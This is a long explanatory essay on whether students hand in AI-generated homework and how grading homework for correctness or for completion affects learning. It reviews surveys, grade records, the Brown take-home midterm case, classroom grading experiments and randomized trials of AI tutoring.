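The *Science* study's figure would mean that two or three students in a class of 40 had submitted AI's work as their own at least once. The Vietnamese figure would mean that nine or ten had, and Gallup's would mean that about 21 regularly checked answers with AI. Even the lowest number would put some honest students at a disadvantage, and the higher ones would make homework marks nearly useless for ranking the class. However, none of these figures comes from Borcherds's students. A survey average can be badly wrong for a single course, especially one full of people who chose mathematics because they like it.

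Some of that use may also be within the rules. The Daily Californian's *‘On our own’* (2026) found that almost 60 percent of the Berkeley classes in its sample allowed some use of AI.

Borcherds could survey his own class, but with 40 students a list experiment would have a margin of error of about ±50 percentage points, judging by how much the UCLA answers varied. An anonymous direct question would probably give him a minimum for the cheating rate, since students have more reason to hide cheating than to invent it. He would learn more by setting one of the week's homework problems again, unannounced, in a short supervised quiz. Some honest students would forget their solutions, but if nearly everyone had solved the problem at home and only half could start it in class, he would have better evidence about his class than any national survey can give him.

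## What grade and exam records show

Grade records avoid the main weakness of surveys because they don't depend on what students admit. After ChatGPT's release, grades rose in some courses where AI could do much of the homework, but the large studies differ on how much, and none focuses on mathematics. Exam records from single courses show much larger changes, but these are harder to interpret.

### The rise in A grades

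*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) reports that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses exposed to AI, a figure that has been widely quoted. Igor Chirikov, who also led the *Science* survey, followed 319 courses at a large public university in Texas every autumn from 2018 to 2025, collecting more than 500,000 grades. Journalists call this a Berkeley study because he works there.

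He had a language model read each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and list the tasks students had to do. He then calculated what share were writing or coding, which he took to be the things AI does best. Grades might have risen everywhere for other reasons, so he compared how they changed in courses with high and low shares of these tasks.

The 13 points are the estimated difference between a course that is all writing and coding and one with none. Writing and coding made up 24 percent of the tasks in the average course, which implies a rise of about three points. The actual share of A's in the average course rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

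Chirikov split the courses at the median, where take-home work counted for 30 percent of the grade. Exposure to AI barely affected the share of A's in courses with less homework, and the effect was 16 points larger, give or take about 13, in courses with more. If AI had helped students learn, or if better students had moved into courses exposed to AI, grades should have risen in exam-heavy courses too. The most likely explanation is that students handed in AI's work. This fits the incentive argument, which predicts bigger changes where homework counts heavily.

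The study is a weak guide to mathematics, though. Only about 1 percent of the tasks were coding, so it is mainly a study of writing. A course of problem sets and exams would presumably be in the comparison group, classed as having almost no work AI could do, even though AI could do most of its homework by 2025. If grades rose in those courses as well, the true effect of AI is larger than Chirikov's estimate.

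In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the grade in each of 1,391 courses at a public university in the Midwest came from unsupervised work, such as homework (including problem sets), essays and take-home exams. They used syllabi from 2019 so that instructors' later reactions to AI wouldn't affect the measure. If students were letting AI do this work, grades should have risen most in the courses where it counted most.

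They found little sign of this. Compared with a course that had no unsupervised work, one that relied on it entirely gained between 0.01 and 0.07 grade points on a four-point scale. They ruled out a gain of more than 0.11 points, about a third of the difference between a B- and a B.

The estimate is a range because it depends on how much the pandemic still affected grades in 2023. In 2020 and 2021, most courses moved online, relied more on take-home work and probably became more lenient, and they were still returning to normal when ChatGPT appeared. The lower figure is the estimate if the pandemic's effects on grades had vanished by 2023, and the higher figure is the estimate if they had persisted in full. The estimated rise in A grades is 11 points under the first assumption and 3 under the second, so these results don't clearly contradict the ones from Texas.

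A third study, *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, covers about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. Grades rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mostly on take-home work. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that this rise is not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons.

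The three studies' results differ on who gained. According to the incentive argument, weak students have the most to gain from AI, and Hausman and colleagues found the largest gains among them. But in Texas the change was at the top of the grade scale, where A-minuses and B-pluses became A's, and in the Midwest there was a similar lack of change among students with strong and weak records.

Final grades may change little even when students use AI heavily. If an instructor gives a fixed share of A's, every student's homework score could rise from 75 to 98 without changing the average grade. Instructors can also set harder assignments, which would offset higher scores. In a mathematics course where homework counts for only 20 percent, even the largest effect that the Midwestern data allow would be about 0.02 grade points, too small to notice.

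### Serrano's take-home midterm

Individual exam scores can show more. Roberto Serrano teaches a course on welfare economics and social choice theory at Brown University, which Svrluga (2026) describes as advanced mathematical economics in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*. His students write proofs, so his exams are closer to Borcherds's subject than most of the other evidence here.

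Serrano normally holds exams in person. After a deadly shooting on campus in December 2025, he let students take the spring midterm at home to ease the pressure. They had eleven hours for a test he designed to take two, and promised not to use books or notes. Topaz and Bahl (2026) note in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that about 30 students usually take the course, but 86 enrolled after he announced the format.

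Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that the class averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm and that 40 students got full marks. Earlier midterms had averaged between 65 and 80 by most accounts, and Serrano had made this one harder.

One question had a short, direct proof, but many students gave a convoluted argument by contradiction, and ChatGPT produced the same argument when Serrano gave it the question. Students who often studied together handed in identical papers that lost points on the same questions, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). Some of the cheating may have been ordinary collaboration.

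Serrano then announced that the final would be in person. If its grades roughly matched the midterm's, the midterm would count. Otherwise he would void the midterm and make the final worth 80 percent of the course grade. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of those 27 had reportedly scored 100 on the midterm.

| | Take-home midterm | In-person final |
|---|---|---|
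| Supervision | None | Proctored |
| Time allowed | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| Average for the 59 students who finished | 95.7 | 48.8 |
| Averages in earlier years | 65 to 80 | 65 or higher |

*Scores out of 100.*

Only one of the 59 students scored higher on the final than on the midterm, by four points. Three got zero. Nineteen failed even after Serrano lowered the pass mark to 40. He voided the midterm and concluded that at least 50 of the original 86 had used AI on it.

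People discussing the case online suggested innocent explanations: students do better with more time and less anxiety, the final may have been harder, the take-home format may have attracted a different sort of student, and a class that averages 96 is more likely to drop than to improve.

Other factors probably played a part too. Cheating on the midterm would explain why its average was 16 points above the top of the usual range, but not why the final average was 16 points below the lowest Serrano had recorded. Either the final was unusually hard or the students were unusually badly prepared, perhaps because they had relied on AI all semester or because many had enrolled for the easy format. The midterm's 16 extra points also aren't that extreme. Topaz and Bahl cite a comparison from before ChatGPT in which unsupervised classes scored 10 to 20 points higher than classes watched by webcam,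 though some of that gap was presumably due to cheating too.

They found a better test in the individual scores, which Inside Higher Ed had published without names. Suppose each score is a student's command of the material plus some luck. A harder exam or a more anxious class lowers everyone's score by a similar amount, but students who did well on the midterm should still tend to do well on the final. In Topaz and Bahl's model, command of the material varies between students with a standard deviation of 12 points and luck has a standard deviation of 7. The correlation between the two exams should then be

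12² ÷ (12² + 7²) ≈ 0.75.

Many students scored the maximum of 100 and others left the course, which lowers the expected correlation to between 0.4 and 0.7. The actual correlation was 0.06.

To test whether even that could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the final scores among the students at random. Midterm and final scores were no more closely related in the real data than in the shuffled data. In simulated classes, the same test detected a link of the expected strength more than 90 percent of the time, so the class was probably large enough for the test to detect such a link.

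This is strong evidence against the simple innocent explanations. However, midterm and final scores would also have been unrelated if the final tested quite different skills, and the scores alone can't distinguish that from cheating. Serrano's other evidence can, because a change in the final wouldn't explain why ChatGPT's odd proof appeared in the midterm papers. Many students very likely cheated on the midterm, but the scores don't support any particular number, including Serrano's figure of 50.

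### What an average can reveal

Brown's administrators told Serrano to report cheating cases individually, which he called "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. He had good evidence about the class as a whole but much weaker evidence about any one student.

If scores in an ordinary class have a standard deviation of 14 points, as in Topaz and Bahl's model, about one student in eight scores at least 16 points above the average every year. A high score is therefore no evidence against anyone. But good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a whole class. The average of 86 students would normally vary by only about 1.5 points by chance, and a rise of 16 points is more than ten times that.

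A large class doesn't help an instructor rule out causes of high marks that affect everyone, such as an easy exam or extra time. The instructor has to check for those separately, for example by reusing questions of known difficulty. Even when cheating is the only plausible cause left, some students with full marks may have earned them. Serrano voided the midterm for everyone, which avoided having to identify the cheaters but also took marks away from honest students.

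Borcherds offers the same kind of evidence when he says that averages rise in online exams, but he doesn't give scores, earlier averages or suspicious proofs like those that make Serrano's case persuasive.

### Failing grades in Berkeley computer science

In spring 2026, 35 percent of students failed CS 10, a Berkeley computing course for near-beginners, and just under 11 percent failed CS 61A, an introductory programming course. Huber (2026), in *Number of students failing UC Berkeley computer science, engineering classes 'soars'*, takes these figures from the Daily Californian. Under the department's guidelines, about 7 percent of students in such courses should get a D or an F.

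Dan Garcia, who taught both courses, blamed the failures on students who let AI do their work and "at exam time just really aren't ready". He also said that close to 30 students had been caught cheating on take-home exams, so penalties may account for some of the failures.

Gireeja Ranade, who taught a course on optimization, said many of her students struggled with linear algebra, which they were supposed to know already. One student told her that their linear algebra class had allowed AI and the internet on both homework and exams. Weak preparation may therefore be partly due to AI use a semester or two earlier. Instructors also blamed understaffing, which would hurt students whether or not they used AI.

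More A's in Texas and more F's at Berkeley could both result from students handing in AI's work, which raises their grades if homework counts most and lowers them if exams do. But an explanation that fits both rises and falls is hard to test with final grades. AI use also doesn't easily explain why the failure rate was three times as high in CS 10 as in CS 61A, since students in both courses had the same tools and the same professor. Beginners may rely on AI more, or CS 10 may have had a problem that had little to do with AI.

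### Does homework still predict exam scores?

If students do their own homework, the ones who do it well should tend to do well in exams. That link was never perfect, because students copied homework long before ChatGPT. Palazzo and colleagues were studying copying in MIT physics by 2010, and Glass and Kang published an eleven-year study of it in 2020. Topaz and Bahl cite research showing that requests in five science and technology subjects to Chegg, a "homework help" site, nearly tripled from the spring and summer of 2019 to the same months of 2020.

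Topaz and Bahl also describe a pandemic-era study of 18 courses at another Midwestern university, where unsupervised online exam scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the same students' supervised results. Unsupervised exam scores were still somewhat informative at that point, though homework scores may already have been less so.

The clearest change since then is in computing. *Argus* (2026) describes software that scores homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, students with higher scores did slightly better in exams (a correlation of 0.16), and in 2022 and 2023 there was almost no correlation. By spring 2026, students with higher scores tended to do worse, with correlations of about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final, which involved less coding.

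The 2020 figure is evidence against the possibility that weak students simply write code that looks like AI's. If they did, the software would have given them high scores in 2020 too, and the correlation would already have been negative. It is still unclear how much AI use lowered exam results, because students who are already struggling may be the ones who use it.

*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) reports a contrary result from a course that openly allowed AI. Students reported how much they used it on each assignment, then took short written quizzes in person. Reported use had no meaningful linear relationship with quiz scores. Students may have misreported their use, but the quizzes were based on the assignments, so anyone who let AI write the code had a good reason to understand it before class.

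For mathematics, the best evidence comes from Wenzhou-Kean University in China. In *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, Wang, Xia and Ye (2025) compared homework scores with supervised exam scores in courses taught by the same instructor. The correlation was about 0.5 in business calculus but only 0.2 to 0.3 in the more advanced Calculus III. They conclude that homework in advanced courses has largely stopped measuring understanding.

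That may be right, but the classes were small. With 28 students, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the two courses may not differ. The study also has no results from before ChatGPT. And if nearly everyone gets full marks on homework, the correlation will be low even when students do the work themselves, because homework scores vary too little to predict much.

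For someone in Borcherds's position, the more useful finding is that scores followed much the same pattern on online homework and on handwritten homework marked by teaching assistants. Asking for written working therefore doesn't seem to keep AI out. A student can copy a chatbot's solution onto paper in a few minutes.

The Decoder also reports on a study of more than 26,000 secondary school students in central China. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing practice. However, the drop is surprisingly large, and students who started using AI may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their exam scores.

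### Separating the grading rule from AI

None of these records can isolate the effect of grading homework for correctness. The Texas and Midwestern studies measured how much homework counted towards the grade but didn't separate grading for correctness from completion credit. AI should raise homework marks a good deal when work is graded for correctness, but hardly at all when students get credit for completing it.

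Final grades are also the wrong outcome for judging Borcherds's change, because completion credit can raise them even when students learn nothing extra.

Even a comparison of supervised exam scores is reliable only if instructors' reasons for no longer grading homework for correctness were unrelated to cheating. An instructor who suspects that half the class is using AI is more likely to make that change than one who doesn't, so the courses that change may already have had worse exam results. AI also improves every year, so students in the year after the change have better tools than those in the year before.

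Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, a colleague of Serrano's, told The Brown Daily Herald that his students now combine "perfect performance" on homework with "poor performance" on tests, so he now gives homework less weight. Sylvia Kuo, another colleague, already grades homework on effort, which is close to what Borcherds does. She still sees odd answers that use terminology she never taught, and her students' exam scores have fallen in the past year, although the content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade.

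Kuo's experience suggests that some students will use AI even when right answers earn them nothing. But her students' scores might have fallen further if she had been grading for correctness, and there is no second section of her course for comparison.

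## Experiments on grading homework

Kuo had no second section to compare with hers, but some instructors did, mostly long before ChatGPT. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on the effects of changing homework marks. Far more students hand in homework when it earns marks, and exam scores often rise by a few points out of 100. Most of these experiments compared homework that earned marks with homework that earned nothing, so they are better evidence about ungraded homework than about Borcherds's completion credit. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment while students had access to AI.

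### Marks or nothing in three economics courses

In autumn 1998, an economics professor at Syracuse University fell seriously ill as classes began. The colleague who took over thought it was too late to make problem sets count, so that section got the same problem sets as three others but no marks for them. *Incentives and Student Learning* (Grove and Wasserman, 2006) compared the 96 students in that section with the 143 in the others, where the best four of five problem sets made up 15 percent of the grade. Everyone had the same lectures, exams and answer keys.

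After adjusting for students' other grades and their SAT mathematics scores, Grove and Wasserman found that students whose homework was graded scored 2.3 points higher on exams. Almost all of this came from freshmen. Grading raised their scores by 4.6 points more than it raised those of older students, whose gain was under a point and could easily have been chance. Exams counted for 95 percent of the grade in the ungraded section and 80 percent in the others, so the ungraded students had, if anything, more reason to prepare for them. But there was only one ungraded section, and it may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed.

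An experiment at East Carolina University avoided that problem by using a coin flip to decide whether students with odd or even ID numbers had to do homework in four economics classes in 2008 and 2009. For students who had to do it, 14 multiple-choice assignments counted for 10 percent of the grade and four tests for the rest. The other students could see the same assignments and answer keys, but their grades depended only on the tests. Grodner and Rupp (2013) report in *The Role of Homework in Student Learning Outcomes* that required homework raised test scores by 5 to 6 percent and mattered most for students who started badly.

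In the working paper *The Role of Homework on Student Learning Outcomes*, students with required homework averaged 71.6 on the tests and the others averaged 69.7, a raw difference of about 3 percent. But 96 percent of the students with required homework stayed to the final, compared with 89 percent of the others. If the students who left were mostly weak, their departure raised the average more in the group without required homework, and the true effect is larger than the raw difference. Failure rates differed much more than test averages, at 5 percent with required homework and 15 percent without it.

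*Making It Count* (Chevalier, Dolton and Lührmann, 2014) studied two successive years of economics freshmen at a University of London college. Both years had weekly online quizzes. The quizzes earned no marks in the first year, but in the second, four counted for 2.5 percent of the course grade each and two for 5 percent. The published version (2017) estimates that a 10 percent weight raised scores on an online exam during the term by 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly three points. Scores on the supervised final also rose by about three points, but its questions changed from year to year.

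| Study | Students | Weight of homework or quizzes | Taking part with marks | Taking part without marks | Exam gain from marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Wasserman | 239 | 15% | 90% did at least four of five | Not recorded | 2.3 points |
| Grodner and Rupp | 421 | 10% | 91%, falling to 73% | 14%, falling to 3% | 5 to 6 percent |
| Chevalier and colleagues | 448 | 2.5% or 5% per quiz | Over 80% | About half in week 1, then fewer | 0.27 standard deviations |

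All three estimates are between two and four points out of 100, which is surprisingly small given the difference in hand-in rates. At East Carolina, students with required homework handed in about 83 percent of it on average, compared with about 7 percent for the others. Many of the students who handed in nothing probably still worked through some of the questions or studied in another way. If they had not practised at all, a two-point gap would mean that doing all the homework raised test scores by only about 2.6 points.

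### How much credit students need

A small amount of credit raises participation a lot. In London, a 2.5 percent weight raised participation in a quiz by 42 percentage points, and a 5 percent weight raised it by 62, about as much as declaring the quiz compulsory. A £20 book voucher for the best score reduced participation by nearly 9 points, presumably because most students knew they wouldn't win it. Participation in the weeks without marks was almost the same in both years, so students don't seem to have saved their effort for the quizzes that counted.

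In *How different incentives affect homework completion in introductory physics courses*, Kontur and Terry (2013) found a similar response at the United States Air Force Academy. They compared 16 course offerings in which homework counted for 0 to 10 percent of the grade. Completion rose almost linearly with the weight, reaching 80 to 85 percent at the 10 percent weight.

The Academy's online system usually allowed five tries at each problem with no penalty until the last, so most students who attempted the homework got full or nearly full marks. The marks worked much like completion credit, except that students still had to reach the right answer eventually, which AI could now do for them on the first try.

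When the Academy stopped grading homework in 2011, instructors gave quizzes based on the homework instead. Kontur and Terry checked the notebooks of 73 students and found that they had done 53 percent of the problems in the semester when quizzes reused homework problems with new numbers. The next semester, when quizzes covered the same concepts but didn't reuse the problems, the figure was 38 percent, even though students could consult their own homework solutions during the quiz. These students lived on campus and had to attend class, so students elsewhere might do even less ungraded homework.

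If 5 or 10 percent of the grade is enough to get most students to hand in homework, there is little reason for a scheme like Borcherds's to make homework worth 20 or 30 percent.

Getting students to do more homework doesn't always raise their test scores. *To Incentivize or Not To Incentivize*, an instructor's account from the University of North Georgia, reports that completion rose to 92 percent after problem sets became compulsory, but final exam scores didn't change significantly. In *A point contingency for homework submission in the graduate school classroom*, Rehfeldt, Walker and colleagues (2010) found that graduate students handed in more homework in weeks when it earned points, but their quiz scores barely changed.

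### Results in mathematics

The evidence from mathematics is mixed. *Does preparing homework really help EE Students pass the final exams?* (2017) cites a 2003 test by Trussell and Dietz, who found that grading homework in one mathematics course led to significantly higher final exam scores.

*A Study of Students' Perceptions of Mathematics Homework Policies* (Vandenbussche, Griffiths and Scherrer, 2013) describes several other comparisons. In a remedial algebra course, students who had to hand in their homework got significantly more A's than students who were assigned the same homework but didn't have to hand it in. In college algebra, collecting homework made no difference to performance, though fewer students dropped out. In a numerical methods course for mechanical engineers, grading one of the three problems set for each class did not improve performance on the final exam.

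Differences in students' experience may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Grading homework helped freshmen at Syracuse but hardly anyone else there, and it did little for the graduate students' quiz scores or the engineers' exam scores. A 2009 study by Geide-Stevenson, cited in the paper on electrical engineering students, found that inexperienced students benefited more from graded assignments. The college algebra result doesn't fit this pattern, since students in that course are usually beginners.

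Borcherds's change is therefore probably less risky in an advanced course than in first-year calculus.

### Completion credit and correctness compared

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Completion Versus Accuracy Contingencies* (Williams and Oliver, 2005) comes closest to testing the choice Borcherds made. Students in four sections of an undergraduate education course took practice exams outside class before each of five real exams. Some sections earned credit for every question they completed, and others only for questions they got right. The students who earned credit only for correct answers did better on both the practice exams and the real exams, which both groups took under the same rules.

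This counts against completion credit, at least as it worked before AI. Students can guess when any answer earns full credit, but they have a reason to open the textbook when the answer must be right. But with only four sections, differences between the classes could explain some of the result. A practice exam is also easier to rush than a proof, since even a poor attempt at a proof requires the student to write something down. If graders reject homework that shows no serious attempt, completion credit may reduce students' effort less than it did in this course.

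Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes behavioural research, describes a related experiment on quizzes with 81 students in a course on the psychology of learning. The instructor assigned online quizzes before each class and alternated between giving and not giving points for right answers. The site describes the effect of the points as positive and medium-sized.

Students expect to do about as much homework whether it is graded for completion or for correctness. Vandenbussche and colleagues asked 610 engineering students taking mathematics courses how various policies would affect the amount of homework they did, on a scale where 2 meant no effect and 4 meant much more homework. Grading for completion averaged 3.19 and grading for correctness 3.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. Putting homework questions on exams (3.60) or quizzes (3.43) scored higher.

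The survey and the education course are compatible, since students may hand in just as much homework under completion credit but take less care over it. Completion credit also takes little work to run, which would help explain why instructors used it well before AI. In the nine electrical engineering courses covered by the 2017 paper, for example, instructors marked weekly homework only for effort.

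### Copying before AI

In these older experiments, homework marks were usually far from perfect. Students at East Carolina averaged 76 percent on the required homework they handed in, and students in North Georgia averaged 63 percent on the compulsory problem sets. Some students surely copied, but a class that mostly copied from good sources would have scored higher. Most students still had to work harder to earn more marks.

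Chevalier and colleagues looked for copying by checking whether students who started a quiz within a minute or two of many others scored higher, as they might if friends were working together. They found no sign of it. In physics, researchers had detected copying on the Academy's online system by looking at how long students took on each problem.

*The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013) reported that weaker physics students who completed more homework seemed to do worse in exams. It used similar checks to test whether copying was the cause. These students' exam scores had no visible relationship with the time they spent per problem, and leaving out everyone who had completed more than 90 percent of the homework gave no evidence of copying either. The homework may have been too hard to teach these students much, in which case marks for correctness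 would have pushed them towards work that didn't help.

AI removes some of these clues. Two students who ask a chatbot separately don't need to start at the same time or hand in the same mistakes. Online platforms can still record suspiciously fast answers, as the ALEKS data show, but a written proof comes with no record of how long it took.

Learning & the Brain's *How to make sure homework really helps* explains Glass and Kang's hypothesis that students who look up the answers to practice questions score high on the practice but low on the final because they never had to remember anything. If that is correct, the old experiments are a good guide to whether marks get students to submit homework, but not to what students now learn from it.

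### Whether students stop trying

In the East Carolina experiment, tests counted for the whole grade, and by the end of the semester almost no students without a homework requirement were handing any in. Critics of Borcherds's change can reasonably object that students will stop trying if right answers earn nothing. One reply is that exams still reward practice, especially when they make up most of the grade, but the East Carolina results weaken that reply as a defence of ungraded homework.

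Completion credit answers the objection better, because it still gives students a reason to hand something in. Students probably take less care with the work, though, and results from the education course suggest that this can lower their exam scores. The drop is likely to be smaller than the two to four points between marked homework and homework that earns no credit, since completion credit keeps part of the incentive.

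Whether it is better to stop grading for correctness depends on how many students use AI because of the marks. Suppose that grading for correctness raises the exam scores of students who do their own homework by two points compared with completion credit, and that each student who switches to AI because of the marks loses six points, as in the earlier worked example. The class average is then the same under both rules if a quarter of the students switch, because 0.25 × 6 = 0.75 × 2. If the gain for students who do their own homework is only one point, the break-even share falls to one in seven. Students who would use AI under either rule don't affect the comparison.

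So Borcherds could be right to stop grading for correctness in his own class, while a colleague with more honest students, or better ways of catching cheating, could be right to continue. The average effect of marks can also differ from their effect on particular groups of students. In London, marks raised quiz participation by about 30 percentage points more among the weakest quarter of students than among the strongest. Weak students also have the most to gain from AI, so the students who used to respond best to marks may now be the most likely to respond badly to them.

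### The missing experiment

Recent experiments with AI, including the one by Contractor and Reyes, have varied who could use it, but not how much homework was worth. UMass Amherst describes one that allowed AI in a course's afternoon section but not in another section. No experiment has directly tested Borcherds's central causal claim, that marks for right answers push students to use AI.

An instructor could test this fairly simply by flipping a coin, as at East Carolina, to decide which half of a class gets completion credit and which half gets marks for correctness, then giving everyone the same supervised exams. Students graded for correctness might resent classmates who get credit just for completing the work. Artés and Rahona (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Grading Incentives on Student Learning*, used a design that could avoid this. They studied nearly 300 Spanish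 students taking the same class, and the final exam included questions related to both graded and ungraded problem sets. An instructor could similarly alternate between completion credit and grading for correctness each week, so that every student worked under both rules.

Finding enough students is harder. Test averages at East Carolina had a standard deviation of about 12 points. With that much variation, an experiment that splits the class would need roughly 570 students under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference. Adjusting for earlier grades and test scores, as Grove and Wasserman did, could reduce this to about 230 each. An experiment that splits a class of 40 in half could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points, or 7 with the adjustment, so Borcherds would probably need to combine results from several courses or years.

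## Experiments on AI help and learning

Borcherds's worry about homework rests on the assumption that students learn less when they let AI do their practice. The earlier worked example used the same assumption, with an invented loss of six exam points. Randomized experiments support this assumption fairly well for students who ask AI for finished answers. Students who ask for hints or explanations usually learn about as much as they would without AI, and sometimes more. But most experiments lasted only an hour or two, and hardly any involved proofs.

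### The Turkish experiment

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand mathematics students different kinds of help with practice problems, then tested them without help. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in 2025, but the details here come from an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

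Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher first went over a topic and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so students who had learned from the practice were well prepared. Practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

Only the practice differed between the groups. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions:

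- Some classes had only their textbooks and notes.
- Some had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that usually gave the solution to anyone who asked.
- Some had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
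|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

*Scores out of 100. The AI rows add each tool's estimated effect to the average without AI.*

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and made no measurable difference to exam scores. Exam scores were low to begin with, so the 17 percent drop amounts to only 5.4 points, or 0.19 standard deviations.

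Bastani and colleagues think that students with GPT Base were mostly copying. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message themselves, GPT Base got the problem right only 51 percent of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, even though students who read the solutions carefully should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

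The students may have done badly on the exam because they had studied wrong answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Current chatbots rarely get this kind of exercise wrong. As a rough check, the researchers' estimates imply that on problems GPT Base always got right, using it raised practice scores by 36 points and lowered exam scores by 3.5, with a margin of about five points either way on the exam figure. Copying from a more accurate chatbot would therefore raise homework scores much more, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it would still lower exam scores.

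### A chatbot that had the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a newer model, GPT-5, which was given the solution to every problem in advance. The participants were American adults recruited online. In the larger of two experiments on fractions, 585 people solved three easy problems alone, then eleven more with or without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three last problems.

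People who had used the AI condition's chatbot, or at least had access to it, solved 71 percent of the last three, compared with 77 percent for the others. The gap is 0.20 standard deviations, almost the same as in Turkey, and wrong answers can't explain it. (The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57 against 74 percent, but its screening probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI.)

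The participants' own reports of how they used the chatbot are more revealing:

| Main use of AI | Share of the AI group | Last three problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so some of these differences may come from motivation. But the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions. The answer-seekers also skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 7 percent among people who never had AI. Skipping could matter more for proofs, where a student may have to spend an hour stuck.

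Participants in this experiment earned a flat fee and nothing extra for right answers, which is similar to completion credit without an exam. Most of those with AI still used it mainly to get answers. Participants in Turkey, whose practice scores counted, also commonly asked for answers. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but removing marks for correctness doesn't lead everyone to ask for hints instead of answers. Unlike Borcherds's students, who have an exam, Liu and colleagues' participants had no reason to care how they would do without AI.

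### When AI taught well

The most striking result in AI's favour comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a custom AI tutor with a class in which students worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor. Each of the 194 students learned one topic in class and another with the tutor, and took a test right after each lesson. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the estimation method.

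The tutor worked from Kestin's teaching notes. According to KQED, it had instructions to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer, and the researchers warned that unguided use of ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. The experiment also compared AI with a class, not with doing homework alone. It is good evidence that AI can teach new material, but little evidence about how much a student learns by pasting a problem set into a chatbot.

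An ordinary chatbot can help too. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. About half of that gain remained a week later, though chance could more easily explain the later result.

Students who only had AI do the writing handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI. When they wrote without AI a week later, they had lost that advantage. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, but only about six students used AI this way, so the evidence is weak.

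### Answers, hints and trying first

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomized trials that compared students who had AI with students who didn't, on tests that both groups took without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Only two of the trials were in mathematics, both in schools, and four were in medicine or dentistry. Many used AI that the researchers had set up to teach, so the positive average doesn't mean that copying from AI is harmless.

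One of the mathematics trials is the Turkish experiment. In the other, the LearnLM Team, which develops Google's educational AI, randomly assigned 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone either to use a guided version of Gemini in half their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. In one of the university trials, Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich a Java exercise to do with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave structured help, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more.

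| Experiment | Learners | AI and comparison | Unaided test | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school students, mathematics | Ordinary chatbot or no AI | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same school | Hint-giving tutor or no AI | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | 585 adults, fractions | Chatbot with solutions or no AI | Minutes later | −0.20 |
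| Kestin and colleagues | 194 university students, physics | Custom tutor or active class | Straight after | +0.73 to +1.3 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, technical topics | Any AI or no AI | One week later | +0.21 |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 university students, programming | ChatGPT or no AI | After a 90-minute exercise | −0.01 |
| LearnLM Team | 1,423 school students, mathematics | Guided tutor or usual lessons | End of eight weeks | +0.26 |

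The best evidence that the form of help matters comes from experiments that gave all participants the same AI but steered some towards learning with it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and steering raised later test scores in four of them. In Turkey, withholding answers raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations. Among 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering, a structured sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78 standard deviations.

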